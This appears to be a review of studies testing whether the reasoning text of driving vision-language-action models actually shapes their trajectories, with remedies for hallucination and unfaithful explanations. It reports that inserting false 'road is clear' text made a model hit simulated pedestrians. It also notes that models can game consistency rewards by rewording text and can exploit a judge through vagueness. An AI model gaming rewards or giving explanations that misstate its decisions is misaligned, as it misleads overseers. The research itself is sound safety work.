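The table gives each model's average Δ, measured as ADE in metres. DriveLM supplied 799 scenes and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset supplied 349 driving events.

| Model and data | Deletion | Filler | Borrowed decision | Reversed decision | Negated decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
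| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Alpamayo 1.5's plan changed with all three edits to the decision, by 14 to 19% of its camera effect. Alpamayo R1's plan changed clearly with the reversed decision (15%) but hardly at all with the borrowed and negated ones (2 to 3%). If R1 used the meaning of its text consistently, the negated decision, "there is no need to slow down", should have clearly changed its plan too.

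AutoVLA's and ORION's driving outputs changed most when their reasoning text was removed or replaced with filler. Averaged over both models, those two edits had 15.65% of the camera effect, compared with 3.26% for the three edits that changed the decision in the text. AutoVLA showed this pattern on both datasets, so the choice of scenes doesn't explain it. Manalu and colleagues conclude that for these two models, having some text matters more than what the text says about driving.

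That conclusion is less secure for AutoVLA than it appears from the numbers, because the edits covered different shares of each model's text. Alpamayo writes a single sentence, and Manalu and colleagues changed all of its content. AutoVLA writes a structured chain of reasoning, and they changed only the block that gives the reasons for the action. In ORION, they changed only the justification that follows the recommended action. The unedited text in both of these models could still support the original plan. For example, if ORION's text still recommends slowing down, a new justification for speeding up may have little effect.

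Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text (0.005) moved the plan no further than paraphrasing it did, whereas inserting a contradictory text moved the plan by more than half a metre. The planner evidently responds to the text but usually produces much the same plan without it, probably because the text normally repeats what the planner could already get from the images and ego data.

### Is 19% a small effect?

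Manalu and colleagues treat 19% as weak, but blanking the cameras is a severe change that rarely occurs in training, so most other changes look small by comparison.

Another way to judge the effect is to calculate how far the plan would move if the planner followed the edited text completely. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a 6.4-second plan, and the edit changes the text from keeping speed to stopping. Braking at 2 m/s² would leave the car 39 metres short of the original end point, and the ADE between the two plans would be about 13.5 metres. If the edit instead changes a half-metre nudge to the left into one to the right, following it completely would move the end point by only one metre.

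An average of 0.639 metres would therefore mean that the model followed the edited text almost fully if every edit reversed a small nudge, but hardly at all if every edit turned cruising into stopping. The edits changed speed, direction or both, and the average combines them. The end points moved by 2.09 metres on average, which is more than a reversed nudge would usually produce and far less than a full stop would. Alpamayo 1.5 probably follows its text partly, but the percentage doesn't show how that varies between kinds of manoeuvre.

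### Removing the pedestrian

The edits described so far test how the reasoning text affects the plan. Testing whether a pedestrian made the car slow down requires removing the pedestrian from the images. Manalu and colleagues removed objects named in the reasoning text of the Alpamayo models and AutoVLA.

The team located each object in every relevant camera frame, corrected the outlines by hand and filled the gap with artificial background. Five people rated the results of three removal tools. ObjectClear scored highest, averaging 4.61 out of 5, partly because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. A red glow left on the road could still reveal a braking car, so the team discarded scenes with such traces and kept 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote a new reason and planned a new trajectory.

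None of the new texts cited the removed object. This is good evidence that the object references depend on the images, unlike some models' answers to DriveBench's questions about black images.

However, the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left for a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected the outputs by hand and don't report how many mismatches they found, so it's unclear how common they are.

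The experiment removed only objects that the text named, so it also can't identify causes that the text left out. If the text mentioned only a pedestrian but the car slowed for the vehicle ahead, showing this would require removing the vehicle as well and comparing the two changes in the plan.

### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited texts with unedited trajectories. They selected outputs in which the text specified a move to the left or right, then checked whether the car ended up to the left or right of its initial heading.

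| Model and data | Matches | Share | Median distance between "left" and "right" end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% | not given |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% | 0.01 m |

For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the direction of the trajectory no better than chance. Manalu and colleagues take this to mean that these statements do not reliably describe the trajectory. But their way of measuring direction could produce the same result even if every text were correct.

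They used the sideways position of the end point, measured from a straight line along the car's initial heading. On a bend, the road itself carries the car away from that line. Over a distance L on a curve of radius R, the sideways shift is roughly

L² / (2R)

At 10 m/s, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up about 4.1 metres to the side. If it also moves half a metre the other way to pass a parked car, its measured sideways displacement is still in the direction of the bend.

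Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, found an output from Alpamayo 1.5 in which the text and the trajectory only appear to contradict each other. In the text, the car nudges left because a trash bin is sticking out into the lane. The car does move 1.5 metres left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The trajectory still ends 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading because the lane bends to the right.

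Yu and colleagues tested how well language models judge whether text and trajectory match. Adding the car's position within its lane corrected false reports of a mismatch on 21 outputs. In 16 of these, measuring the car's sideways movement from the lane instead of from its initial heading changed the result by at least a metre.

If bends are usually larger than nudges and equally likely to go either way, about half of all correct texts will appear wrong. The Alpamayo figures of 46% and 49% are consistent with this. AutoVLA's 7-metre separation suggests that many of its stated directions refer to real turns, which any method would easily detect. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and the turn.

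Bends in the road may not fully explain the result. They spread out the end points of both groups, but genuine nudges should still leave the "left" group somewhat further left. For Alpamayo 1.5, the medians are only a centimetre apart. However, with 155 outputs and end points that vary by many metres, random variation could easily mask a difference of a metre. Measuring the same trajectories from the centre of the lane would show whether there is one.

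Human judgements suggest a better match. Yu and colleagues' annotators found that the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of 100 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5. Those 100 exclude texts that the annotators considered ungrounded, unsafe or incoherent, and they include easier-to-match manoeuvres such as keeping the lane. The 26 mismatches are still a substantial problem.

### Agreement without causation

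Even a perfect match between text and trajectory wouldn't show that the text affected the driving. ORION is the clearest example. The Uber team ran ORION and both Alpamayo models through simple CARLA scenes, each with one important feature: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Three language models labelled each text by majority vote, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with a human's on 200 samples.

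To measure agreement between the text and the planned change in speed, the team classified each as accelerating, maintaining speed or decelerating. Some outputs fit two classes, and the team counted any overlap as a match. *VLADriveBench* reports these results, which vary with the scene and the distance to the feature. The last row gives the change in planned distance on an empty urban road when the team inserted text about stopping for a pedestrian.

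| | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, pedestrian in the lane | 50–72% | 19–21% | 17–19% |
| Hallucination, pedestrian crossing | 32–55% | 2–3% | 2–4% |
| Agreement between text and driving, all scenes | 74–100% | 40–100% | 13–100% |
| Effect of the inserted pedestrian text | +0.19 m at 3 s | −0.04 m at 2 s | −0.35 m at 2 s |

ORION hallucinated much more than the Alpamayo models in the pedestrian scenes, mostly by describing vehicles that weren't there. In a manual check of 126 of its texts, 14.3% contained contradictions, compared with less than 0.2% for Alpamayo. The Alpamayo models did worse in scenes with a stopped car in the next lane, where they often misdescribed what the car was doing, for example by saying it was overtaking. R1 hallucinated in up to 40% of its outputs for these scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5 in up to 22%.

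Despite its hallucinations, ORION had the most consistent agreement between text and driving. Part of this agreement arose because both the text and the planner usually favored accelerating. At speeds between 2 and 4 m/s, the text called for accelerating in 86% of 1,653 measurements, and the planner accelerated in 83%. Two unrelated outputs with these rates would match about 74% of the time. The text and the planner matched exactly 93% of the time, so they also responded to something in common.

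The scene is probably the common cause of the text and the driving, since images of a red light could prompt both the word "stop" and the braking. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, as summarised by Yu and colleagues, found that when fog or noise changed Alpamayo R1's text, its trajectory moved 5.3 times as far as when the text stayed the same. A common cause could explain this too, since worse damage to an image may change both the text and the trajectory.

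#### Shuffled words

The Uber team replaced all three of ORION's answers about the scene, which avoids the problem of leftover text in the experiment by Manalu and colleagues. On the empty urban road, texts that called for stopping for a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made ORION plan to travel about 0.2 metres further in three seconds. When the simulated car followed these plans, the pedestrian text raised its average speed from 6.45 to 8.17 m/s.

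The team looked for a text that did slow the car and took one that ORION had written just before braking. This text shortened the plan by 0.426 metres on average, although its stated decision was to maintain speed and follow the lane. Shuffling its words at random still shortened the plan by 0.417 metres. Replacing every word with "depicts", which occurred in all of ORION's texts on that road, shortened it by 0.818 metres. Repeating "depicts" 150 times in each answer shortened it by 3.7 metres.

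ORION's text can therefore change its driving, but the meaning of the words has little to do with it. The number of words clearly matters, and the team's braking texts were shorter than the text ORION had written. This difference in length could have masked an effect of meaning, but only a small one, because a shuffled text and its original gave results only a centimetre apart.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) measures this kind of failure in ordinary language models. It calculates how often a model's answer follows from its own intermediate step, and how often the answer still follows after someone changes that step. The second rate counts only cases that pass both checks. A large gap between the two rates means that the model looked consistent, but its answers often did not follow from the changed step. ORION would probably have a large gap.

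#### Disagreement with causation

Alpamayo 1.5's text and driving, by contrast, agreed only 13% of the time at medium range from a stopped car in its lane. The Uber team attributes the low scores at close range to the model braking early and soon crawling while still generating text about slowing down. Even so, replacing the text changed the model's plans in the expected direction. On the urban road, text about a stationary car shortened the plan by 0.391 metres at two seconds, and text about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.083 metres.

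*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between the text and the action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. It defines faithfulness strictly, with the text as the only route from the scene to the action. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right. ORION illustrates why agreement is not sufficient. Alpamayo 1.5 seems to show that agreement is not necessary either, but only under a looser definition, in which the text just has to affect the action. Its text is only one of the action expert's inputs, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) notes, so it can influence the plan and still disagree with it when the images and past motion keep the plan going in another direction.

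### When the text overrides the camera

An effect of 0.391 metres at two seconds corresponds to very gentle braking:

2 × 0.391 / 2² ≈ 0.2 m/s²

The effect was much larger when the simulated car followed its plans and received the same text at every step. With the stationary-car text, it was 2.1 metres behind the normal run after two seconds, 10.2 metres after four and 20.1 metres after 5.9. With the pedestrian text, it was 14.9 metres behind by the end. The text about accelerating made no clear difference.

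Steady braking at 0.2 m/s² would shorten the distance travelled in 5.9 seconds by only about 3.4 metres, so something must have amplified the effect. A likely cause is the car's own motion. Once the text has slowed the car slightly, the ego data show it slowing, and planners tend to continue whatever the car has been doing. The Uber team didn't test this explanation.

They then put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted a text at every step stating that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without the inserted text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time. With it, the results were:

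| Obstacle | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The team explains this by visual salience, or how much an obstacle stands out. If the images provide strong evidence of an obstacle, the planner stops regardless of the text, but if the evidence is weaker, the text can override it. This seems plausible, but each row has only four trials, and the results for the two pedestrian positions differ by a single collision. Cars and pedestrians also differ in ways other than size. The comparison does establish that false text can prevent a correct response that the model would otherwise have made.

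A planner that followed its text completely would presumably have hit the stopped car as well. Giving the text more control over the driving makes it a better explanation, but potentially makes the car less safe because hallucinations also affect the driving more.

### Three verdicts on Alpamayo 1.5

The third verdict is the most extreme. From their masking experiment on one scene, Chembu and colleagues concluded that Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory component never reads the text. The three studies differ in almost every respect:

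| | Chembu and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues | *VLADriveBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | No influence | Weak influence | Strong influence |
| Scenes | One recorded scene from nuScenes | 349 events in NVIDIA's own data format | Two empty simulated roads, plus three obstacle tests |
| Inserted text | Five incompatible manoeuvres | Changed decisions, filler or nothing | Braking or accelerating |
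| Check on insertion | None described | Own text and a paraphrase | Own text, with identical stored values |
| Yardstick | Spread of the plotted paths | Effect of blanking the cameras | Planned distance, distance driven and collisions |

The "weak" and "strong" verdicts describe effects of similar size. If a plan braked at 0.2 m/s² for Alpamayo's full 6.4 seconds, its ADE from the original plan would be about 1.3 metres, roughly twice the 0.639 metres that Manalu and colleagues measured. Their effect looked small because they divided it by the effect of blanking the cameras. The Uber team emphasised Cohen's d, which divides an average effect by its spread. A d of about −1 means the braking was fairly consistent, even though each plan changed only slightly. The Uber team also measured distances and collisions for a car that received the same false text repeatedly, whereas Manalu and colleagues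 examined single plans.

Much of the remaining difference could come from how familiar the images were to the model. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real drives, which look different from CARLA's graphics. The Uber team expects this difference to make the model rely less on the images and more on the text, so it treats its effect sizes as upper limits. The team's test roads were also empty except for a green light on one of them, so the images contained little that could counteract the text. Manalu and colleagues used recordings closer to the model's training data, so their figure of 0.639 metres is probably the better guide to ordinary driving.

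The "no influence" conclusion fits some of this evidence. In the same experiment, Chembu and colleagues found that masking Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning left its path unchanged when the model had the images and past motion. This is consistent with the shift of only 0.005 metres when the reasoning was deleted. A half-metre shift could also be hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long.

But visual salience can't explain why the text still had no effect after Chembu and colleagues masked the images and past motion. That could happen if the inserted text never reached the action expert. The other two teams checked their methods by re-inserting the model's own text, and both found that editing the text had an effect. Their evidence should carry more weight than Chembu and colleagues' result, which comes from one scene and lacks that control.

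#### Which models had reinforcement learning

Both teams found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to its text more than Alpamayo R1 does. Both also report that the released Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning and the released R1 was not, and the Uber team attributes the difference in response to this training. According to *VLADriveBench*, the training was specifically meant to align text and action.

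It's less clear that this training explains the difference. Manalu and colleagues write that the two models differ only in their later training, but the Uber team says Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data. If so, any of the three changes could be responsible. The size of the difference is also uncertain. The Uber team describes R1's effects as three to five times weaker, but the ratios of its own averages are 1.6 for the accelerating text, 5.9 for the stationary car and 8.0 for the pedestrian.

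Other evidence gives little reason to expect reinforcement learning to automatically strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning and its driving. Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after this training on 200 samples. The later version often planned a path closer to the human driver's even when its reasoning was no better or had become worse. *RFEval* (2026) found that this kind of training can make reasoning less faithful in ordinary language models. The choice of what to reward probably matters more than whether a model is trained this way at all.

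### A correct report with no effect

Editing the reasoning text can't show whether an explanation gives the right cause. ORION's statement that it is stopping for a red light may be correct even if shuffling the words doesn't change its braking. To check this, an experimenter has to change the light, then other things in the scene, and see whether the text mentions the ones that changed the plan.

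Editing the reasoning text can change the driving even if the original text had no effect. Alpamayo 1.5 brakes when someone inserts a false obstacle into its reasoning text, but deleting the sentence it wrote itself usually changes nothing. So on a typical drive, the sentence may be accurate but unnecessary for planning. As with the mirrored driving history, the model's response to conflicting inputs also may not show what happens when the inputs agree.

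Text can also influence the car's driving when it describes things that aren't there. On a simulated suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its text described nonexistent speed bumps and animals. When the Uber team replaced that text with the sentence about accelerating on a clear road, the car completed the route in all four trials. The original text had evidently helped to hold the car back, so it would count as faithful in a text-editing test even though it described the road inaccurately.

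## Making explanations more accurate and more faithful

Explanations can have different faults, which need different remedies. One explanation may affect the driving but describe speed bumps that don't exist, while another may correctly mention a red light but have no effect on the driving. Developers have mostly worked on one such fault at a time, and fixing one often leaves the others unchanged.

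### Borrowing reasons from similar drives

RAG-Driver is meant to reduce hallucination by showing the model two similar drives and the reasons people gave for them, so that it can answer by analogy. Yuan and colleagues report that the model's reasons had a CIDEr score of 83.1 when the search for examples used appearance alone, compared with 109.1 with their trained search. The model also needed training with retrieved examples, because without it the model responded to them with random strings.

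Yuan and colleagues treat the higher scores as a sign of less hallucination, but CIDEr only measures how well the wording matches reference text. They didn't measure how often the text describes things that aren't there. They report one case where the model wrote that the car was slowing for a stop sign that didn't exist, and they suspect this happened because a small model had learned a spurious correlation from limited data.

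Retrieval could also cause such errors. When a car slows near a crosswalk, the search will tend to find other cars slowing near crosswalks, and people's explanations of those drives probably mention pedestrians. The model then has two examples that suggest a pedestrian, whatever the current images show. Replacing them with examples that give different reasons would show how much the model copies. RAG-Driver also takes about four seconds per round on a data-centre GPU, so its text would arrive too late to guide a car at a crosswalk.

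### Looking before deciding

In *X-Driver*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the VLM LLaVA to work through four sub-tasks before planning: objects, traffic lights, traffic signs and lanes. At the crosswalk, the model would first give the pedestrian's position and size, then decide whether she needs attention and why, and only then choose a manoeuvre and a path.

In the CARLA simulator, the version with sub-tasks completed 18.1% of 220 routes, compared with 15.2% for a version without them, a difference of about six routes. On a set of 50 routes, the figures were 24.0% with sub-tasks and 19.8% without.

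Liu and colleagues conclude that the sub-tasks reduce hallucination, but these results measure driving performance. Their object test is closer to a measure of hallucination. The model reported 3,165 objects in scenes that contained 3,191, and about 68% of its reports overlapped sufficiently with a real object. The other thousand or so include real objects in the wrong place as well as invented ones, so the test doesn't give a hallucination rate, but it does show how much error can enter at the first step. The same network handles both perception and planning, so X-Driver has no independent check that would catch an invented pedestrian before it affects the decision.

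### Choosing the caption closest to the consensus

Other models can provide an outside check. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, collect several captions of one scene and select the one that differs least from what they have in common. An encoder turns each caption into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and the lists become the rows of a matrix M. The method then splits this matrix into two parts:

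M = R + E

R contains the strongest shared patterns, enough to account for 95% of the variation in M, and E contains the remainder. A caption's hallucination score is the length of its row vector in E, and the method selects the caption with the lowest score.

Long and colleagues tested this on 300 scenes from nuScenes with three small VLMs. They shrank the images and increased the randomness of the output to provoke errors, so the results don't show how often these models normally hallucinate. Single captions were free of hallucination 71 to 80% of the time. Ranking ten captions from the same model raised this to between 73 and 81%, and ranking captions from all three models together raised it to 87%. Most of the benefit therefore came from mixing models, which tend to make different mistakes. The method took 0.84 seconds per scene. Having the models debate and revise their captions took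 about two to three times as long and reached 79 to 82%.

The method fails when the models make the same mistake. Suppose a scene contains a vehicle ahead, a parked van, a crosswalk and a pedestrian. Nine of ten captions mistake the pedestrian for a cyclist. If we represent each caption by a 1 for everything it mentions and a 0 for everything it doesn't, the same calculation gives these scores:

| Captions | Vehicle | Van | Crosswalk | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Hallucination score |
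|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with the error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| One correct caption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.24 |

The correct caption comes last. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct an object that every model hallucinates, but in this example it fails when only a large majority do. Shared errors are likely when models have learned from similar images, or when they rely on what street scenes usually contain.

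Consensus may also favour captions that make few specific claims. In the street scene that Long and colleagues print with its scores, the winning caption mentions parked cars, a person near the kerb and light traffic, but avoids errors about colour by not giving any vehicle's colour. A caption that left out the person might also have ranked well, and the researchers didn't count omissions.

Another weakness of the winning caption as a driving explanation is that it may come from a model that had no part in planning the manoeuvre. The text can then become more accurate while its connection to the decision weakens.

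### Training the text and the manoeuvre to match

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward for agreement between text and action. During reinforcement learning, a program converts the planned trajectory into simple manoeuvres, such as slowing or steering left, and compares them with those in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. Other rewards cover the quality of the trajectory and the reasoning. NVIDIA reports that this training raised consistency by 37% and a judge model's score for the reasoning by 45%.

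A model can earn the consistency reward by changing either its driving or its text. If the text describes a stop but the trajectory carries on, the model can learn to stop or learn to write that the car is carrying on. Changing the text makes the description accurate but gives the text no influence over the manoeuvre. Agreement may also be lower in unfamiliar settings. Alpamayo 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, yet its text and driving agreed as little as 13% of the time in the Uber team's simulated scenes.

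Renz and colleagues trained SimLingo, a 2025 model, in a way that makes language harder to ignore. Ordinary recordings pair each scene with a single path, so a model can learn to predict the path from the images alone. They instead paired the same simulated scene with several instructions, such as speeding up, slowing down or changing lanes, and calculated a matching path for each. Because the images are identical, the model needs the instruction to predict the right path.

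This teaches the model to follow instructions from outside, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use the reasons it writes itself. In *CausalDriveBench*, SimLingo's path usually stayed the same in hypothetical cases, although those cases used real camera images instead of simulated ones and described events instead of giving instructions.

Counterfactual VLA, which Peng, Ding and colleagues introduced in December 2025, has the model write a sequence of manoeuvres, predict what would happen if the car carried them out, and correct them before generating the trajectory. At the crosswalk, it might propose keeping its speed, predict that this would bring the car too close to the pedestrian, and propose yielding instead.

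Peng and colleagues selected training scenes in which replacing the model's proposed manoeuvres with the human driver's improved its trajectory. That can happen only if the trajectory depends on the stated manoeuvre, so their selection method includes a small intervention. They report up to 17.6% better trajectory accuracy and a 20.5% improvement in safety metrics. These gains don't show that the model revised its plan for the reason it gave. An experimenter could test that by changing the reason before the model writes its correction and checking whether the correction changes too.

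Most VLAs generate their output from left to right, so the reasoning can't adapt to a trajectory that comes later. dVLM-AD, also from December 2025, uses a diffusion language model that starts with blanks and fills in the reasoning and trajectory over several rounds. Its developers report 9% better consistency between stated behaviour and trajectory than in comparable left-to-right models. But the trajectory can also influence the reasoning. The model may choose a trajectory early and then fill in a reason that fits it, which is hard to distinguish from rationalisation. Better consistency is therefore even weaker evidence than usual that the reasoning shaped the trajectory.

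### Pinocchio: scoring each step of the reasoning

An explanation can match the manoeuvre even if its reasoning steps are false or incoherent. Foutter and colleagues therefore trained a critic called Pinocchio to check those steps, and used its scores to train a planner. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the planner chose its action.

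Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification for the manoeuvre and a manoeuvre label, such as "follow lead vehicle, lane keeping". It then outputs 24 waypoints covering six seconds. In their strict definition of faithfulness, each step depends only on the one before it:

p(path, text | images) = p(description | images) · p(justification | description) · p(label | justification) · p(path | label)

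No usable planner could satisfy this definition literally, because the path has to fit the car's speed and the shape of the road, and the label includes neither. The definition is better understood as an ideal in which the text contains the whole decision.

Testing it would require editing the text, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical as a training method. They use five consistency checks instead:

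1. Does the scene description fit the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the manoeuvre label fit the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the labelled manoeuvre?
5. Does the path carry out what the justification describes?

They argue that a strictly faithful planner would pass all five checks, while a planner that passes all five might still compute its path in some other way. The second claim is certainly right, but the first holds only if every step is also sensible. If a planner hallucinates a pedestrian, describes her, and brakes because of that description, it fails the first check even though its text controlled the braking. The checks therefore measure a mixture of accuracy and coherence, which is valuable but isn't the same as the text's causal influence on the driving.

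#### How the critic learned

Pinocchio is a VLM with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 40,000 records in four equal groups. The first group contained reasoning that Google's Gemini wrote for human drives, and the second contained the planner's output before reinforcement learning. In the third, the researchers swapped one part of a record with the same part of another. In the fourth, Gemini introduced a subtle contradiction, for example by changing the justification so that it supported a different manoeuvre.

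Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every check as consistent or inconsistent. On 100 records, excluding ties, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%, a measure that gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent examples. It was weakest on the first two checks, at 81% and 78%.

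The second check is defined as comparing the justification with the scene description, but the prompt that produced the labels has Gemini compare the justification with the image and ignore the description. None of the labels therefore show whether the justification is consistent with the description.

#### Rewards and results

Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States, using GRPO with 16 outputs per scene. The reward was

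R = −ADE + Σ log P(consistent) + format

where the sum runs over the five checks, and P is the probability that Pinocchio assigns to "consistent". The format term is +1 for output with the required structure and −10 otherwise.

If Pinocchio gives every check a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one check falls to 0.1, the sum becomes −2.72. That single failure penalizes the planner as much as an extra 2.2 metres of average trajectory error, so it can't easily make up for the failure by doing well on the other checks.

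They compared this reward with four alternatives, all starting from the same planner. One rewarded only a low ADE. Another used a VLM judge, with the prompt from *Alpamayo-R1*, to compare the planner's output with the reference text and path. ADE-Reason gave a higher reward if the planner's text made the planner's path more probable. ADE-Swap compared the path's probability after the planner's own text with its probability after text for a different manoeuvre.

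The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where no training drives took place. Gemini judged consistency, and "all" means an output passed every check.

| Reward | ADE | All | Description fits image | Path fits label | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| ADE only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
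| VLM judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| ADE-Reason | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| ADE-Swap | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent output overall, 3.9 percentage points ahead of the VLM judge and 18 ahead of the ADE reward. Its lead over the VLM judge was 2.4 points on American scenes. Its trajectory error was about 4% higher than the ADE reward's. The VLM judge was better at keeping descriptions true to the image, so it may be the better remedy for hallucination.

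### Faithfulness or its appearance

Gemini wrote the planner's reference reasoning, labelled the critic's training data and graded the results. Pinocchio's reward therefore trained the planner to satisfy a critic that had learned to imitate Gemini, and some of the planner's lead may come from learning what Gemini accepts. The human annotators provide some reassurance, but they judged records from the critic's dataset, which the researchers assembled before this training. Reinforcement learning tends to exploit a judge's errors, so people still need to check the trained planner's output.

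The instructions require Gemini to accept a justification as consistent with the path if it is vague and makes no specific claim about the car's motion. A planner could therefore pass the fifth check more often by replacing "slowing to let the pedestrian cross" with "proceeding with care", which would make its explanations less informative. Foutter and colleagues don't report how specific the texts were. Vagueness probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because scores also improved on the fourth check, which uses manoeuvre labels from a fixed list.

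The comparison also can't show which reward gave the text the most influence over the path. ADE-Swap comes closest to rewarding that influence, but its 43.9% score measures consistency, so its planner might depend on its text more or less than Pinocchio's does. Finding out would require editing the text of both trained planners, as Manalu and colleagues did with Alpamayo. The DriveMind experiments are a reason not to assume the answer, because their planners learned to mention more of the relevant objects but remained just as sensitive to false ego data.

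Foutter and colleagues did run an intervention on the images. They took 66 German scenes and used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire, a wrong-way vehicle or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text and the path each responded properly, and whether the two responses fitted together. Converted from percentages into scenes, the results were:

| Planner | Text responded | Path responded | Text and path fitted the hazard and each other |
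|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| VLM judge | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| ADE only | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The last column shows five scenes for Pinocchio against three for Alpamayo, a difference that could easily be chance, though the paper describes it as a 1.6-fold improvement. The middle columns show that Pinocchio's path responded properly in at least nine scenes where its text did not. Vague text may have been enough to guide the path in some of them, but more likely the images also affected the path directly. If so, the path doesn't depend on the text alone, even after training for faithfulness.

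### Letting facts veto a path

In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) avoid guessing whether a planner used its text. They freeze an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, and add a separate VLM that fills in a fact sheet about the scene. A fixed rule then compares the planner's candidate paths with the facts and removes any path that contradicts them. If the car's behaviour changes, we can use the rule to trace the change to the fact responsible.

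The fact sheet lists the traffic light and its stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the available width, the adjacent lanes, nearby road users and the free distance before the first required stop. A path fails if it does any of the following:

- leaves the stated free width by more than half a metre
- comes within half a metre of a stated road user
- enters an oncoming lane
- crosses the stop line at a red light
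- overruns the free distance by more than 3 metres

In the crosswalk example, the crosswalk begins 11 metres ahead and plan B ends with the car's front at 12 metres. Plan B passes the last test because it overruns by only 1 metre. The check would reject it only if the fact sheet also listed the pedestrian and the car came too close to her.

#### Are the facts right?

Fine-tuning raised the share of real scenes for which the VLM produced a readable fact sheet from 7% to 100%. In scenes that required a stop, the free distance it gave was within 2 metres of the correct value 72% of the time. However, it still described the way as clear in 20% of those scenes, and it missed about a third of red lights.

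#### Do they help?

The planner chooses from 32 candidate paths, and a simulator scores the result from 0 to 100 for safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort. The main test, navhard, includes difficult situations that follow from earlier driving decisions. Drive-JEPA scored 41.2 without facts. Jain and colleagues compared the fact check with three alternatives: no check, facts from a different scene, and a control that switched to the next-best path in the same frames without using facts.

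| Use of facts | Score | Compared with | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact check, VLM's facts | 43.6 | No check | +2.4 | 0.1 to 4.7 |
| | | Facts from another scene | +3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| | | Control without facts | +2.0 | −0.1 to 4.2 |
| Fact check, exact facts | 45.6 | No check | +4.4 | 2.4 to 6.4 |
| | | Control without facts | +3.6 | 1.7 to 5.6 |
| Input to a learned path ranker | 35.5 | Same ranker without facts | −1.1 | −2.9 to 0.6 |
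| Input to a retrained planning head | 39.4 | Same head without facts | −1.4 | −3.4 to 0.6 |

The control is needed because the planner's first choice may be poor in the frames where the check intervenes, in which case almost any change would help. Driving with the VLM's facts scored 2 points above this control, but the interval for the difference just includes zero. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the advantage over the control is clear. Correct facts can evidently improve the driving, but it is less certain that this VLM's facts do.

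The check changed the path in 1,221 of 5,912 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated reason in only 40% of those cases. The reason is still faithful in the other 60%, because the rule did remove the path for that reason. In the roughly four-fifths of frames where the check changed nothing, it doesn't explain why Drive-JEPA chose its path.

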